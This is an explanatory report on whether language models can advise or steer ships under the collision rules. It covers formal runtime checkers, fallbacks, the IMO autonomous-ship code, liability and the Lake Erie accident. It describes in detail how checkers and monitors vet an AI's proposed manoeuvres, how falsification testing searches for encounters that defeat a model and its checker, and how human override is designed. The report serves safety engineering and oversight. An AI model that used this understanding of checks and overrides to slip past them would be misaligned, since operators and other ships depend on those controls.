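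An electronic chart already stores that information as structured data, so a program can look it up without interpreting a picture. Pyo and colleagues used such data to calculate the correct answers to their distance and bearing questions, and *ENC-Bench* did the same. A model could call the same calculations as a tool. This won't work everywhere, because some waters have only scanned charts and urgent updates may first arrive as diagrams.

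Such a tool would also have to return only relevant facts, because a single irrelevant one made the models much worse at judging chart changes. A tool that returned every buoy and depth within ten miles could do more harm than good.

*VTS-LLM* (2025) similarly turns questions from the shore staff who monitor ships in busy waters into database queries that identify vessels at risk. The database does the searching, and a specialist can read the query to see exactly what the system looked for. A well-formed query can still search for the wrong thing, for example by leaving out ships at anchor. The system informs the shore staff but does not choose manoeuvres.

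A simulator for collision avoidance needs to represent how the officers on other ships will respond. Otherwise it would approve the 30° port turn from the first section, which is safe only if the other ship does not react. *JaxNaviSim* (2026) presents a simulator and benchmark that uses records of real traffic off Singapore and could help researchers study more realistic encounters. The paper states that the simulator does not validate programs for controlling real vessels.

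## Can a manoeuvre be verified before it is carried out?

A runtime checker can test each manoeuvre the language model proposes before the ship carries it out. It predicts both ships' tracks and checks them against formal versions of the rules. If the tracks comply, the ship goes ahead. Otherwise, the checker blocks the manoeuvre and either tests the model's next proposal or switches to a fallback manoeuvre that doesn't depend on the model.

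A runtime check on each proposed manoeuvre can enforce a rule without anyone having to understand how the model reached its answer. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), which sets out a research programme for combining language models with runtime checks, argues that the models' internal reasoning is too opaque to verify before deployment and suggests that regulators may require runtime checks instead. The checker needs only the proposed course and speed from the model, so developers can replace the model without rewriting the checker.

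### A collision rule as a formula

An ordinary logical statement, such as "the target is to starboard", is true or false at a given moment. The collision rules also specify what must happen next and in what order. Temporal logic adds operators to express these requirements.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G *a* | *a* is true at every moment from now on |
| F *a* | *a* is true at some moment from now on |
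| F with the subscript [0, 130] | The same, but within the next 130 seconds |
| *a* U *b* | *a* stays true until *b* becomes true |

Krasowski and Althoff use these operators in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, which builds on a formal version of the rules that they published in 2021. With their time limits filled in and the names shortened, the give-way duty in a crossing is

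$$G\Big(\text{crossing} \Rightarrow \big(F_{[0,130]}\,\text{turn} \;\wedge\; F_{[60,200]}\,\neg\,\text{collision course}\big)\Big)$$

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". "Crossing" is true when another ship is approaching from starboard on a collision course and will still be doing so a minute later. Ships are on a collision course if they would collide within 420 seconds at their present courses and speeds. "Turn" requires a change of course to starboard of at least 20°. Under the formula, the ship has 130 seconds to turn and 200 seconds to end the danger.

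The formula for the stand-on duty uses the "until" operator, U, to require that the ship not turn until it is no longer the stand-on vessel. A separate emergency rule overrides this when a collision is close. None of the formulas includes Rule 17's permission for a stand-on vessel to act earlier.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), a paper on road traffic, distinguishes codification (turning a sentence into a logical structure) from concretisation (deciding exactly what its terms mean). Logic helps with codification, but Krasowski and Althoff had to choose the values of 20°, 130 seconds and 420 seconds themselves, and 20° is less than the 30° that common practice often requires.

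A formula can also give a margin instead of a plain yes or no. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses signal temporal logic, in which F takes the best value within its time window and G takes the worst. For the turn condition, the margin is the largest starboard turn within 130 seconds, minus 20°. A 30° turn to starboard scores +10°, a 10° turn to starboard scores −10° and a 30° turn to port scores −50°.

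An "if … then" formula counts as satisfied whenever its "if" part is false. Müller and colleagues call this vacuous satisfaction and score the two parts separately, so a ship gets no credit for obeying a rule that never applied.

### The checker and the crossing

In the crossing from the first section, the ships will collide in 15 minutes. The table applies the formula to the proposals from that section, made either at once or eight minutes later, when seven minutes remain and the ships are 1.98 miles apart. The assumptions are the same as before.

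| Proposal | DCPA, 15 minutes before (nautical miles) | Checker | DCPA, 7 minutes before (nautical miles) | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° to starboard | 0.37 | Accepts | 0.17 | Rejects: turn too small |
| 30° to starboard | 1.10 | Accepts | 0.51 | Accepts |
| 60° to starboard | 2.12 | Accepts | 0.99 | Accepts |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.34 | Accepts | 0.63 | Rejects: no turn |
| 30° to port | 1.10 | Accepts | 0.51 | Rejects: wrong direction |

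With seven minutes left, the checker does much of what an instructor would want. It rejects the port turn, although that turn would keep the ships as far apart as the 30° starboard turn would. It also rejects the 10° turn, which would clear the other ship by 320 metres but might go unnoticed by its crew.

With 15 minutes left before the collision, every proposal satisfies the formula, because the collision lies beyond the 420-second look-ahead and the "if" part is therefore false. The port turn then removes the predicted collision, so the rule never comes into force, and the own ship crosses ahead of the target without a recorded violation. An officer who acted as early as the average ship in the Norwegian traffic data would have manoeuvred well before this formula required anything.

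The formula is also stricter than the law because it accepts only a turn, while Rules 8 and 16 allow a give-way vessel to slow down instead. The checker therefore rejects slowing to 6 knots, even though this would open a gap of 0.63 miles.

A 20-minute look-ahead would fix one fault by making the checker reject the early port turn, but the checker would then rely on other ships holding their courses for 20 minutes. The longer look-ahead would also greatly lengthen the time during which a stand-on vessel may not turn. Changing "turn" to "turn, or slow down substantially" would fix the other fault but require another threshold. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that people must tune the parameters by hand, for instance so that the checker detects an encounter early enough for the ship to finish giving way before an emergency begins.

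### What guaranteed compliance cost

Krasowski and Althoff tested the formulas with reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. At each step, their program computes which combinations of turning and acceleration comply, and the agent can choose only from those. For a give-way vessel, the program starts with a large enough turn in the correct direction and simulates 40 seconds of motion. If needed, it adds 40-second stages, up to 200 seconds, until it finds a track that stays clear of the target and ends the collision course. A stand-on vessel can only keep its course and speed.

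The guarantee assumes two power-driven ships on the open sea, with no shallows or traffic lanes. It also assumes that the program knows the other ship's position and speed exactly, and that no encounter is under way at the start. The formulas cover head-on meetings, crossings, overtaking, standing on and last-minute action. They use the ship's speed limit in place of the safe-speed rule, and omit fog, narrow channels and the priority of fishing vessels.

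The researchers trained ten agents of each type and tested them on 600 constructed encounters and on 49 encounters from US traffic records.

| Encounters | Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Rule violations per run | Time under fallback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Rewarded for compliance, no checker | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Constructed | Same agent, checker added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |
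| Constructed | Trained with the checker | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |
| Recorded | Rewarded for compliance, no checker | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 | – |
| Recorded | Same agent, checker added after training | 82.4% | 0% | 0 | 1.84% |
| Recorded | Trained with the checker | 78.2% | 0% | 0 | 2.98% |

The zero counts for violations follow from a proof, given the assumptions, while the zero counts for collisions are test results. By the formula for clean records, 600 independent encounters without a collision would be consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.5%, and 49 would be consistent with a rate of up to 5.9%.

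The agents that received the checker only after training are the closest comparison for a general-purpose language model, which also learned without one. In the constructed encounters, they reached their goal about half as often with the checker as without it. Krasowski and Althoff think the checker pushed the agents into situations they had rarely or never explored in training. The drop was only 2.3 percentage points in recorded traffic, where the encounters were easier. A language model might adapt better if its prompt explained why the checker had rejected a proposal, but that would need testing.

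### When no proposal passes

A car can usually brake to a halt in its lane, but a ship has no equally obvious safe state, because stopping in a crossing may leave it in the other ship's path. Krasowski and Althoff point out that the COLREGs don't define how to minimise the risk in an emergency. They therefore could not formally specify or verify the fallback that takes over in those situations.

The fallback starts when the other ship could reach the own ship's predicted path within three minutes. To test for this, the program considers every movement the other ship could make within limits on speed and acceleration. After three minutes, that ship could be up to 730 metres from where a steady course would have taken it. This test works only over short periods. At the assumed top speed of 10 metres per second, the other ship could be anywhere within 9 kilometres of its starting point after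 15 minutes, so hardly any manoeuvre would pass.

The ship's response depends on the other ship's position and course. If the other ship is ahead on a roughly opposite course, the ship turns 90°, sometimes to port. If the other ship is almost astern and a short burst of speed would remove the danger, the ship accelerates. Otherwise, it steers for a point behind the other ship.

The simulated ship is implausibly agile. Its emergency limits would let a 175-metre container ship travelling at 12 knots stop in 26 seconds and within 80 metres, less than half its own length. Real ships of that size need far more room. Lercher and colleagues also use a model of a 305-metre ship with a much lower limit, which would need about eight minutes and 1.5 kilometres to stop from the same speed. A fallback that avoids every collision when used on the first ship could easily fail on the second, so the record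 of no collisions is weak evidence that it would work on a large tanker.

### Filtering a language model's choices on the road

No published maritime system seems to use temporal logic to check a language model's decisions before they are carried out. The closest is Silwal's design, which tests the model's decisions against programmed rules. CORALL has no published procedure of this kind.

The best evidence comes from cars. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), software describes the traffic in words, and a language model ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". A checker converts each pair into a formula and combines it with formal traffic rules. It then calculates every position the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. If there is no such position at some moment, the pair cannot be carried out safely, and the checker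 tries the next. If all three fail, the car brakes to a safe state.

In one German street scene, the user gave the command "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, and its second was to move there at a steady speed. The checker rejected both because of a predicted collision. The third choice, to slow down in the same lane, avoided a collision but failed when the checker also applied the traffic rules. The car was already so close to the one ahead that it could not restore the required distance without braking abruptly, which another rule allows only for the fallback, so the fallback brought the car to a stop.

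The next table shows results from the hardest of three simulated motorway settings, with 30 runs of 30 steps per system. DiLu is an earlier language-model driver without a formal checker.

| Road system | Runs without a collision | Steps free of collisions and violations | Fallback in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 of 30 | – |
| SanDRA, other cars' most likely behaviour, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 of 30 | 25.0% |
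| SanDRA, all their possible behaviour, without traffic rules | 100% | 14.1 of 30 | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all their possible behaviour, with traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 of 30 | 26.9% |

The checker prevented all collisions only when it allowed for everything the other cars might do. When it assumed their most likely behaviour, one run in 30 ended in a crash. Even the strictest version broke at least one traffic rule in almost a third of its steps. Most runs began with the cars too close together, and keeping larger gaps often made this version brake unnecessarily, which also counts as a violation. The fallback was in control more than a quarter of the time, so much of the good record is due to the fallback rather than the language model.

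Lin and colleagues also tried stating the traffic rules in the prompt. This made the model's first choice only slightly more likely to be safe, and they concluded that the rules had to be part of the verification.

A checker for a ship would also need a record of earlier manoeuvres, because Rule 8 warns against a series of small alterations, each of which may look harmless alone. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos (2026) makes the same point about military language-model agents, which rarely break an obligation through a single action. The paper's system tests each action against the history so far and, when it blocks one, names the clause the action would have broken. An officer could use such a message to check whether the rule really applied.

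### Finding mistakes in the formulas

A checker enforces its formulas, including any mistakes in them. For example, according to the text of Krasowski and Althoff's paper, an emergency is over only when the ships are *more* than a set distance apart, but the printed formula requires them to be *no more* than that distance apart. This is probably a misprint, but a proof that the program obeys its formulas would not reveal such a mistake, because the proof takes the formulas as given.

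Language models could help write the formulas. *TR2MTL* (2024) describes a system that uses a model to translate road traffic rules into metric temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that can express durations. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment for the COLREGs. A model could plausibly draft the structure of Rule 15, but the rule's text does not contain the thresholds, so the model would have to invent them or take them from elsewhere. A wrong translation could do more damage than a wrong manoeuvre, since it would affect every later encounter. Specialists would need to review each formula and test it on cases with known answers, such as the collision between *Kiveli* and *Afina I*.

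Testers can also search for failures systematically through falsification, in which a program varies an encounter to push the rule's margin below zero. Müller and colleagues report that Torben and colleagues used this method in 2023 to test existing ship controllers. Müller's group added the failures to an agent's training encounters and found that its compliance became more consistent. The attacking ship must obey the rules that apply to it, so that a violation is the tested ship's fault. Testers could use the same search to find encounters that defeat a language model and its checker together, although each attempt would require many calls to the model.

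Model checking explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach, usually before anyone uses the system. *Formal Analysis of the Contract Automata Runtime Environment with Uppaal* (2025) cites a 2020 paper by Shokri-Manninen, Vain and Waldén on the formal verification of navigation under the COLREGs. *Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2021) applies the technique to a crewless vessel's decision system. Model checking suits a program with a limited number of states, such as the part that switches between standing on, giving way and the fallback. A language model has far too many possible inputs and internal states to search this way.

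### Sensor errors and crowded water

A checker can approve a dangerous manoeuvre if its data are wrong. In the worked crossing, an immediate 10° turn gives a DCPA of 0.37 miles after 13.8 minutes. In that time, an error of 1.5 knots in the target's velocity would become a position error of 0.34 miles, nearly the whole DCPA. For the 60° turn, the position error would be 0.24 miles, against a DCPA of 2.12 miles.

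Patil and colleagues allow for such errors in a conventional planner. They enlarge the target by the greatest expected error in its position and widen the range of forbidden velocities by the greatest expected error in its speed and direction. This protects the ship as long as the real errors stay within those limits, but not against a fishing boat that the sensors miss altogether. Larger margins also leave fewer permitted manoeuvres.

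When several ships are involved, a checker that requires compliance with every rule may reject every manoeuvre. Lercher and colleagues therefore rank the duties. They put avoiding a collision first, based on their reading of Rule 2, and place giving way and standing on below it, with no order between the two. A ship may break a duty only if every alternative would make a collision worse or breach a duty that does not rank below the one broken.

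They tested this in seven simulated encounters with two to four ships. No ships collided. Two encounters ended without a violation, and the other five produced 13 violations, all of which the program could justify in this way. In one of these five encounters, three ships approached in a triangle, each having to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned to starboard, breaking their duty to stand on, because every alternative that kept this duty would have meant giving way less well.

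This approach is a promising answer to the conflicts between duties, but it is not ready for use on ships. Each ship chose its whole track in advance from a fixed list, and a longer list might have included a compliant track. The ships also agreed on their tracks by exchanging messages, which a ship with an ordinary human crew would not do. In the largest encounter, the program examined all 164,934 combinations of tracks. The ranking of duties is the researchers' own interpretation, and no regulator has adopted it. Lercher and colleagues show how an authority could change it, for example by putting duties to fishing vessels above duties to ordinary power-driven ships.

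### Rule 2 and the fishing nets

Ranking collision avoidance above the other duties accounts for Rule 2's permission to depart from the rules, but not for the precautions of ordinary seamanship, which nobody can list in full. The tests with fishing nets show how much this gap matters.

Suppose a language model must give way in a crossing and receives a report of nets to starboard. The checker described above would reject slowing down, because it requires a turn, and would reject a turn to port, because it's in the wrong direction. But it would accept a large turn to starboard, into the nets, because its formulas assume open water. The ship would then be less safe with the checker than with an unchecked model that had good judgement.

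If an engineer adds the nets as an obstacle, the starboard turn fails too and the fallback takes over, but the fallback was also designed for open water. The better remedy is to change the formula to permit a substantial reduction in speed, which the COLREGs already allow. Developers can correct a formula whenever they discover a situation it handles badly, but they cannot foresee every situation, which was the original argument for using a language model.

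An officer could decide the remaining cases. The checker would block the port turn and show the rule it breaks, and the officer could authorise the turn under Rule 2. This preserves human judgement, but the officer must be alert and may not have enough time to decide if a collision is three minutes away.

### What the language model still contributes

If a checker decides which manoeuvres are permissible, an ordinary program could propose them in place of a language model. *SanDRA* had only 12 possible action pairs. A check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to rank its choices, so checking all 12 pairs was faster than running the model. Krasowski and Althoff's ship has 49 possible actions, also few enough to check without a language model. A simple program could then choose the compliant action that keeps the ship closest to its route.

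The language model therefore has to choose better than that program, or use information that the program lacks. Kekatos justifies using language models in military systems on the grounds that their inputs come in words, such as evacuation requests and reports written under time pressure. A ship also receives information in words, including radio calls and warnings to mariners. If another officer says by radio that their ship has lost its steering, a language model can recognise that the ship may no longer be able to give way, while a program that reads only radar tracks cannot.

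One cautious design would let the model add restrictions but never remove them. The model could mark fishing nets as an obstacle, for example, but could not switch off the rule against turning to port. A false report then could not make the checker allow a forbidden manoeuvre. It could still do harm by ruling out the only good turn and triggering the fallback, so the checker would need some confirmation from the sensors before accepting a restriction.

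Better proposals also reduce the need for the fallback. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two models, and both made a safe first choice in more than 99% of 800 recorded road scenes. Across all their experiments, including those with models that were not fine-tuned, the first choice was safe in 90.5% of the scenes where the human driver had stayed in lane, and at least one of the three choices was safe in 98.8%. If the three choices had failed independently, all three would have been unsafe in only about 0.1% of these scenes, instead of 1.2%. The failures evidently clustered in the same difficult scenes, so asking a model for more proposals does not remove the need for a better model.

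For ships, the direct test would run the same checker on proposals from a language model and from a program that picks the compliant manoeuvre closest to the planned route. Captains could compare the resulting tracks without knowing which source produced them. Some of the encounters should involve important facts that arrive only in words. If the captains saw no difference even in those encounters, the language model would be adding delay without improving judgement.

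## What do regulators and ship operators require before such a system may advise or steer?

The government that registers a ship must decide whether the whole ship, including its software and its people, is safe enough to sail. Since July 2026, an international code has guided that decision for autonomous cargo ships. The code is voluntary and sets no pass mark for collision avoidance, so approval depends largely on what evidence each government accepts.

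### The code for autonomous ships

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) at its 111th session in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032.

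That timetable may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called it unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. Governments are supposed to gather experience with the voluntary code first, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how. The committee postponed that discussion to its December 2026 session.

The code's text is in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code calls for autonomous ships to comply with the COLREGs and gives them no privilege over conventional ships, so a ship cannot expect others to keep clear because it has no crew. The ship's navigation system should be able to follow the COLREGs and should change course or speed in good time. Avoiding one danger should not create another intolerable one, so approving a turn into fishing nets would count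 against a checker. The code does not put numbers on "early" or "substantial", so developers still have to choose those thresholds and persuade a government to accept them.

It is unclear whether the code covers a ship whose officers only take advice from a language model. Under the code, a system is "autonomous" if it determines control actions without human intervention, and analysing information counts as a control action, so an adviser that classifies an encounter by itself seems to qualify. But according to the preamble, enhanced automation alone does not make a ship autonomous, and the code applies only where the ship's government finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. A government could therefore reasonably treat an adviser on a normally crewed bridge as ordinary equipment.

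### Who answers when software chose the manoeuvre?

Under the code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation, and should have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time.

Suppose a language model turns a cargo ship to port in a crossing and causes a collision. Rule 2 of the COLREGs holds the owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting the rules, and the code does not transfer that responsibility to the software. The other ship's owners would normally claim against the first ship's owners, as in the *Kiveli* and *Afina I* case, where the judge divided the blame between the ships. The owners who paid could then try to recover money from the software's supplier, depending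 on their contract and national law. The code calls for software to be auditable and traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it. That would help establish what went wrong, but it does not determine how those companies share the cost.

The master's personal responsibility is harder to judge. A master who approved an obviously wrong turn is at fault in the usual way, but one supervising from shore with 30 seconds' warning may have had no real chance to prevent the collision. The code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" before a person takes over, so a late handover would suggest a fault in the system or in the company's procedures. Courts will have to decide how much that excuses the master.

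At MSC 111, one government raised the possibility of strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Proving carelessness could be very difficult when the immediate cause of the damage was a model's choice of a word. The code contains no such rule. According to IMO, the committee also considered separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks unnecessary at this stage.

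### The collision on Lake Erie

A collision in the United States shows that a nominal human supervisor may contribute little. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat ran into an uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie, about six miles from Monroe, Michigan. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) owned the research vessel and was using it to collect water samples, according to Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*. The research vessel became stuck in one of the boat's propeller units. One person suffered a minor injury, and the research vessel, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

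The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in October 2026. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) describes several failures. Only about a foot of the vessel's hull showed above the water. The radar and AIS equipment usual on pleasure boats in the area was unlikely to detect it, and it had no way to sound a warning. It was holding its position automatically, returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. The vessel in effect had no proper look-out, because a remote pilot on shore was monitoring it only passively, which the NTSB judged insufficient.

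The NTSB found that the vessel "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action". No software on board could assess traffic, so the accident was not a case of software misreading Rule 15 or choosing a bad turn. Language models do not appear in the published accounts of the findings.

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the Coast Guard to develop national standards for uncrewed vessels' detectability, collision avoidance and safe navigation, and to put them into federal regulations. It asked NOAA to test its vessels against the kinds of traffic they will meet, and to match remote monitoring to each vessel's autonomy, surroundings and mode of operation. It urged the manufacturer, SeaTrac, to design its vessels to be easier to see and detect.

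The IMO's code covers cargo ships and excludes vessels that a government uses only for non-commercial service, so it would not have filled this gap. Developers may well try out a language model first on small uncrewed craft, because they are cheap and carry nobody, but the rules for these craft depend largely on national authorities.

### What an approval covers

The code sets out an approval process for ships within its scope, from preliminary design through testing to operation. The applicant first describes what the ship will do, which tasks people and software will perform, and the conditions in which each system can work. The standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

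The test plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, their order and timing, and the system's reaction to faults. Such tests would be demanding for the language-model systems described earlier, some of which repeated contradictory distances and times without comment. Simulation can supply part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale tests, so a perfect score on the Imazu problems, or on the scenario sets that MARIN can run, would not be enough. A provisional certificate lets a ship start operating during the tests, in an area and for a period its government specifies.

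The operating limits could make approval more manageable. The code gives the example of a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles. A developer could seek approval and submit evidence only for clear weather, open water and no more than two target ships. The system should detect when it has left those conditions. An ordinary program can count nearby ships and check the chart, so this judgement need not depend on the language model.

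Model updates are a greater difficulty because a provider can change a model on its servers without anyone touching the ship. The code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. To avoid sailing with software that nobody had tested in its approved role, the operator would need either a fixed version with a guarantee that it will remain available, or a model stored on board.

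The code also calls for software to be "transparent and explainable" in all its decisions. A strict reading could exclude any large neural network, but the provision's stated aim is to give the relevant people an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. A developer could probably meet much of that with thorough documentation and a readable runtime checker. Doing so would be harder with a commercial model whose maker does not disclose its training data. Printing a fluent explanation beside each manoeuvre would not solve the problem, since CORALL's model wrote its explanation after it chose the action.

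Governments often rely on classification societies, which inspect and certify ships and their equipment. One of these, the Indian Register of Shipping, has certified collision-avoidance software. Such a certificate is evidence about language models only if the certified product contains one, and it does not amount to approval of the whole ship. A buyer needs to know which software version and encounters the society tested, and whether the certificate covers advice or direct control.

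### A language model that prepares the data

The UK Hydrographic Office, which publishes nautical charts, and the company Marine AI have a project that uses a language model for a more limited task. The model turns sailing directions and radio warnings into structured data for other software. Sailing directions are books that describe coasts, harbours, currents and local dangers. Radio warnings tell ships about recent hazards, such as an unlit buoy or a drifting container.

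This work suits a language model better than choosing a heading does, because the input is prose and an ordinary program can check parts of the output, such as whether a position lies at sea and whether a warning has expired. A specialist can also review the data from sailing directions long before a ship needs it. There is less time to review radio warnings. One minute of latitude is one nautical mile, so a single wrong digit could misplace a hazard by a mile or more.

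Accuracy figures for such a system should count missed hazards separately from invented ones. An invented hazard might cause a needless detour, but an officer has some chance of noticing the error on the display, whereas a missed hazard would not appear there. Even perfect extraction of hazards would only give the officer or the avoidance program better information about where the ship can safely turn, and would not show that the ship obeys the COLREGs.

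### How much time is there for advice?

The longer an adviser takes to respond, the less time the officer has to read the recommendation, check it and act. In the crossing from the first section, a collision is due in 15 minutes. The DCPA a turn achieves is proportional to the time left before the collision when the ship turns. If the company requires ships to pass at least one nautical mile apart, a 30° turn must begin 13.7 minutes before the predicted collision, which leaves 80 seconds for the model and the officer together. A model that takes 58 seconds, as DeepSeek's did in the Navigation-GPT tests, would leave the officer 22 seconds.

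With a 60° turn, the ship can wait until 7.1 minutes before the collision, which leaves almost eight minutes to respond. These figures ignore the time a real ship needs to turn, but they show that no single response time is fast enough in every case, because the limit depends on when the system detects the target and which manoeuvre it recommends. An operator should therefore ask for the time from detection to the officer's order, measured with real officers, as well as the model's speed.

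A system that commands the rudder doesn't have to wait for an officer's approval, but rare delays matter more than they do for a system that only advises. A model that decides once per second makes about 2.6 million decisions in 30 days. If one request in 100,000 never returned an answer, that would happen about 26 times in that period. An average response time wouldn't reveal these failures, so the evidence has to include the slowest responses and show what the ship does when no answer comes.

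### Losing the connection

If an adviser loses its connection, the officer should be able to carry on without the adviser. The officer can do this only if they have kept a look-out and formed an independent view of the traffic. The display must also make clear that the last recommendation is out of date, since a turn that was right three minutes ago may now be wrong. The natural test is to cut the connection during an encounter in a bridge simulator and compare the officers' manoeuvres with those of officers who never had the adviser.

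A ship commanded by a model needs a fallback that still works if its connection is lost. The code calls for predefined fallback states that people can test in advance and that avoid harm to other ships. Depending on the risks, the ship should have more than one independent fallback.

Holding the present heading would be a poor choice if the connection failed during a turn. If the ship in the crossing had turned only 10° of a planned 60°, its DCPA would be less than 0.4 miles instead of about 2.1. The other ship's officer might have seen the turn begin and assumed it would continue. Tests should therefore interrupt the connection before, during and after a manoeuvre, and while the ship has a duty to stand on.

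The officer or master must also be able to take over. The code calls for an override that is simple to operate, works immediately and is independent of the system it controls, so a stop instruction typed into the same language model would not qualify.

### Records that an investigator can use

The code calls for ships to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions. For a language model, a useful record would contain the sensor data, the full prompt, the model's version and settings, the results of any tool calls and the complete answer. These records are easy to store, since a month of decisions at one per second and five kilobytes each takes up about 13 gigabytes.

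When the software only advises, its record must also include what it showed the officer and when, and what the officer did. Otherwise, an investigator could not tell whether the officer followed bad advice or rejected good advice. When the software steers, the record should instead link each answer to the checker's result, the rudder command and the person supervising at the time.

Thirty days of records may be too few for finding patterns. A company that notices in March that its ships keep turning late would want the records from January. Legal disputes last much longer. The trial judgment on the *Kiveli* collision came four years after the collision, so operators need a procedure for preserving data after an accident. They should also preserve access to the version of the model that was in use, because they would have to run that version again to find out whether it would usually give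 the answer in the log.

### Officers who trust the advice too much or too little

Even accurate advice does not guarantee a safer ship. Let *e* be the share of encounters in which the advice is wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that the officer catches and corrects. Let *r* be the share of good advice that the officer rejects, and *q* the chance that the officer's replacement is wrong. The share of encounters that end with a wrong manoeuvre is then

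$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,r\,q$$

Suppose the advice is wrong in 10% of encounters. The officer catches and corrects 80% of these errors, but also rejects 5% of the good advice and replaces it with a wrong decision a tenth of the time. The final decision is then wrong in about 2.5% of encounters. If the same officer working alone would make the wrong decision in 2% of encounters, the adviser has made the ship slightly less safe.

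Now suppose a better model is wrong in only 1% of encounters, but officers have come to rely on it and catch only 20% of its errors. The ship's error rate is then 1.3%, roughly half what it was, even though the model's error rate has fallen tenfold. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing the model alone isn't enough to tell whether the adviser helps.

To measure *c*, researchers would have to give officers some wrong advice in a simulator, with and without a persuasive explanation. If 59 officers each received one wrong recommendation and all rejected it, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 5%. The officers should not know the test is about bad advice, or they will check more carefully than they would at sea.

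Supervising a system that steers by itself is probably harder, because the manoeuvre goes ahead unless someone notices the mistake. The remote pilot on Lake Erie was in a similar position. A realistic trial would last for hours, with long uneventful periods before an unannounced failure. It would measure how soon the supervisor noticed and whether there was still time to act. It should also include correct manoeuvres that look alarming, because a master who overrides a proper starboard turn halfway through and turns back to port could cause the collision the software was avoiding.
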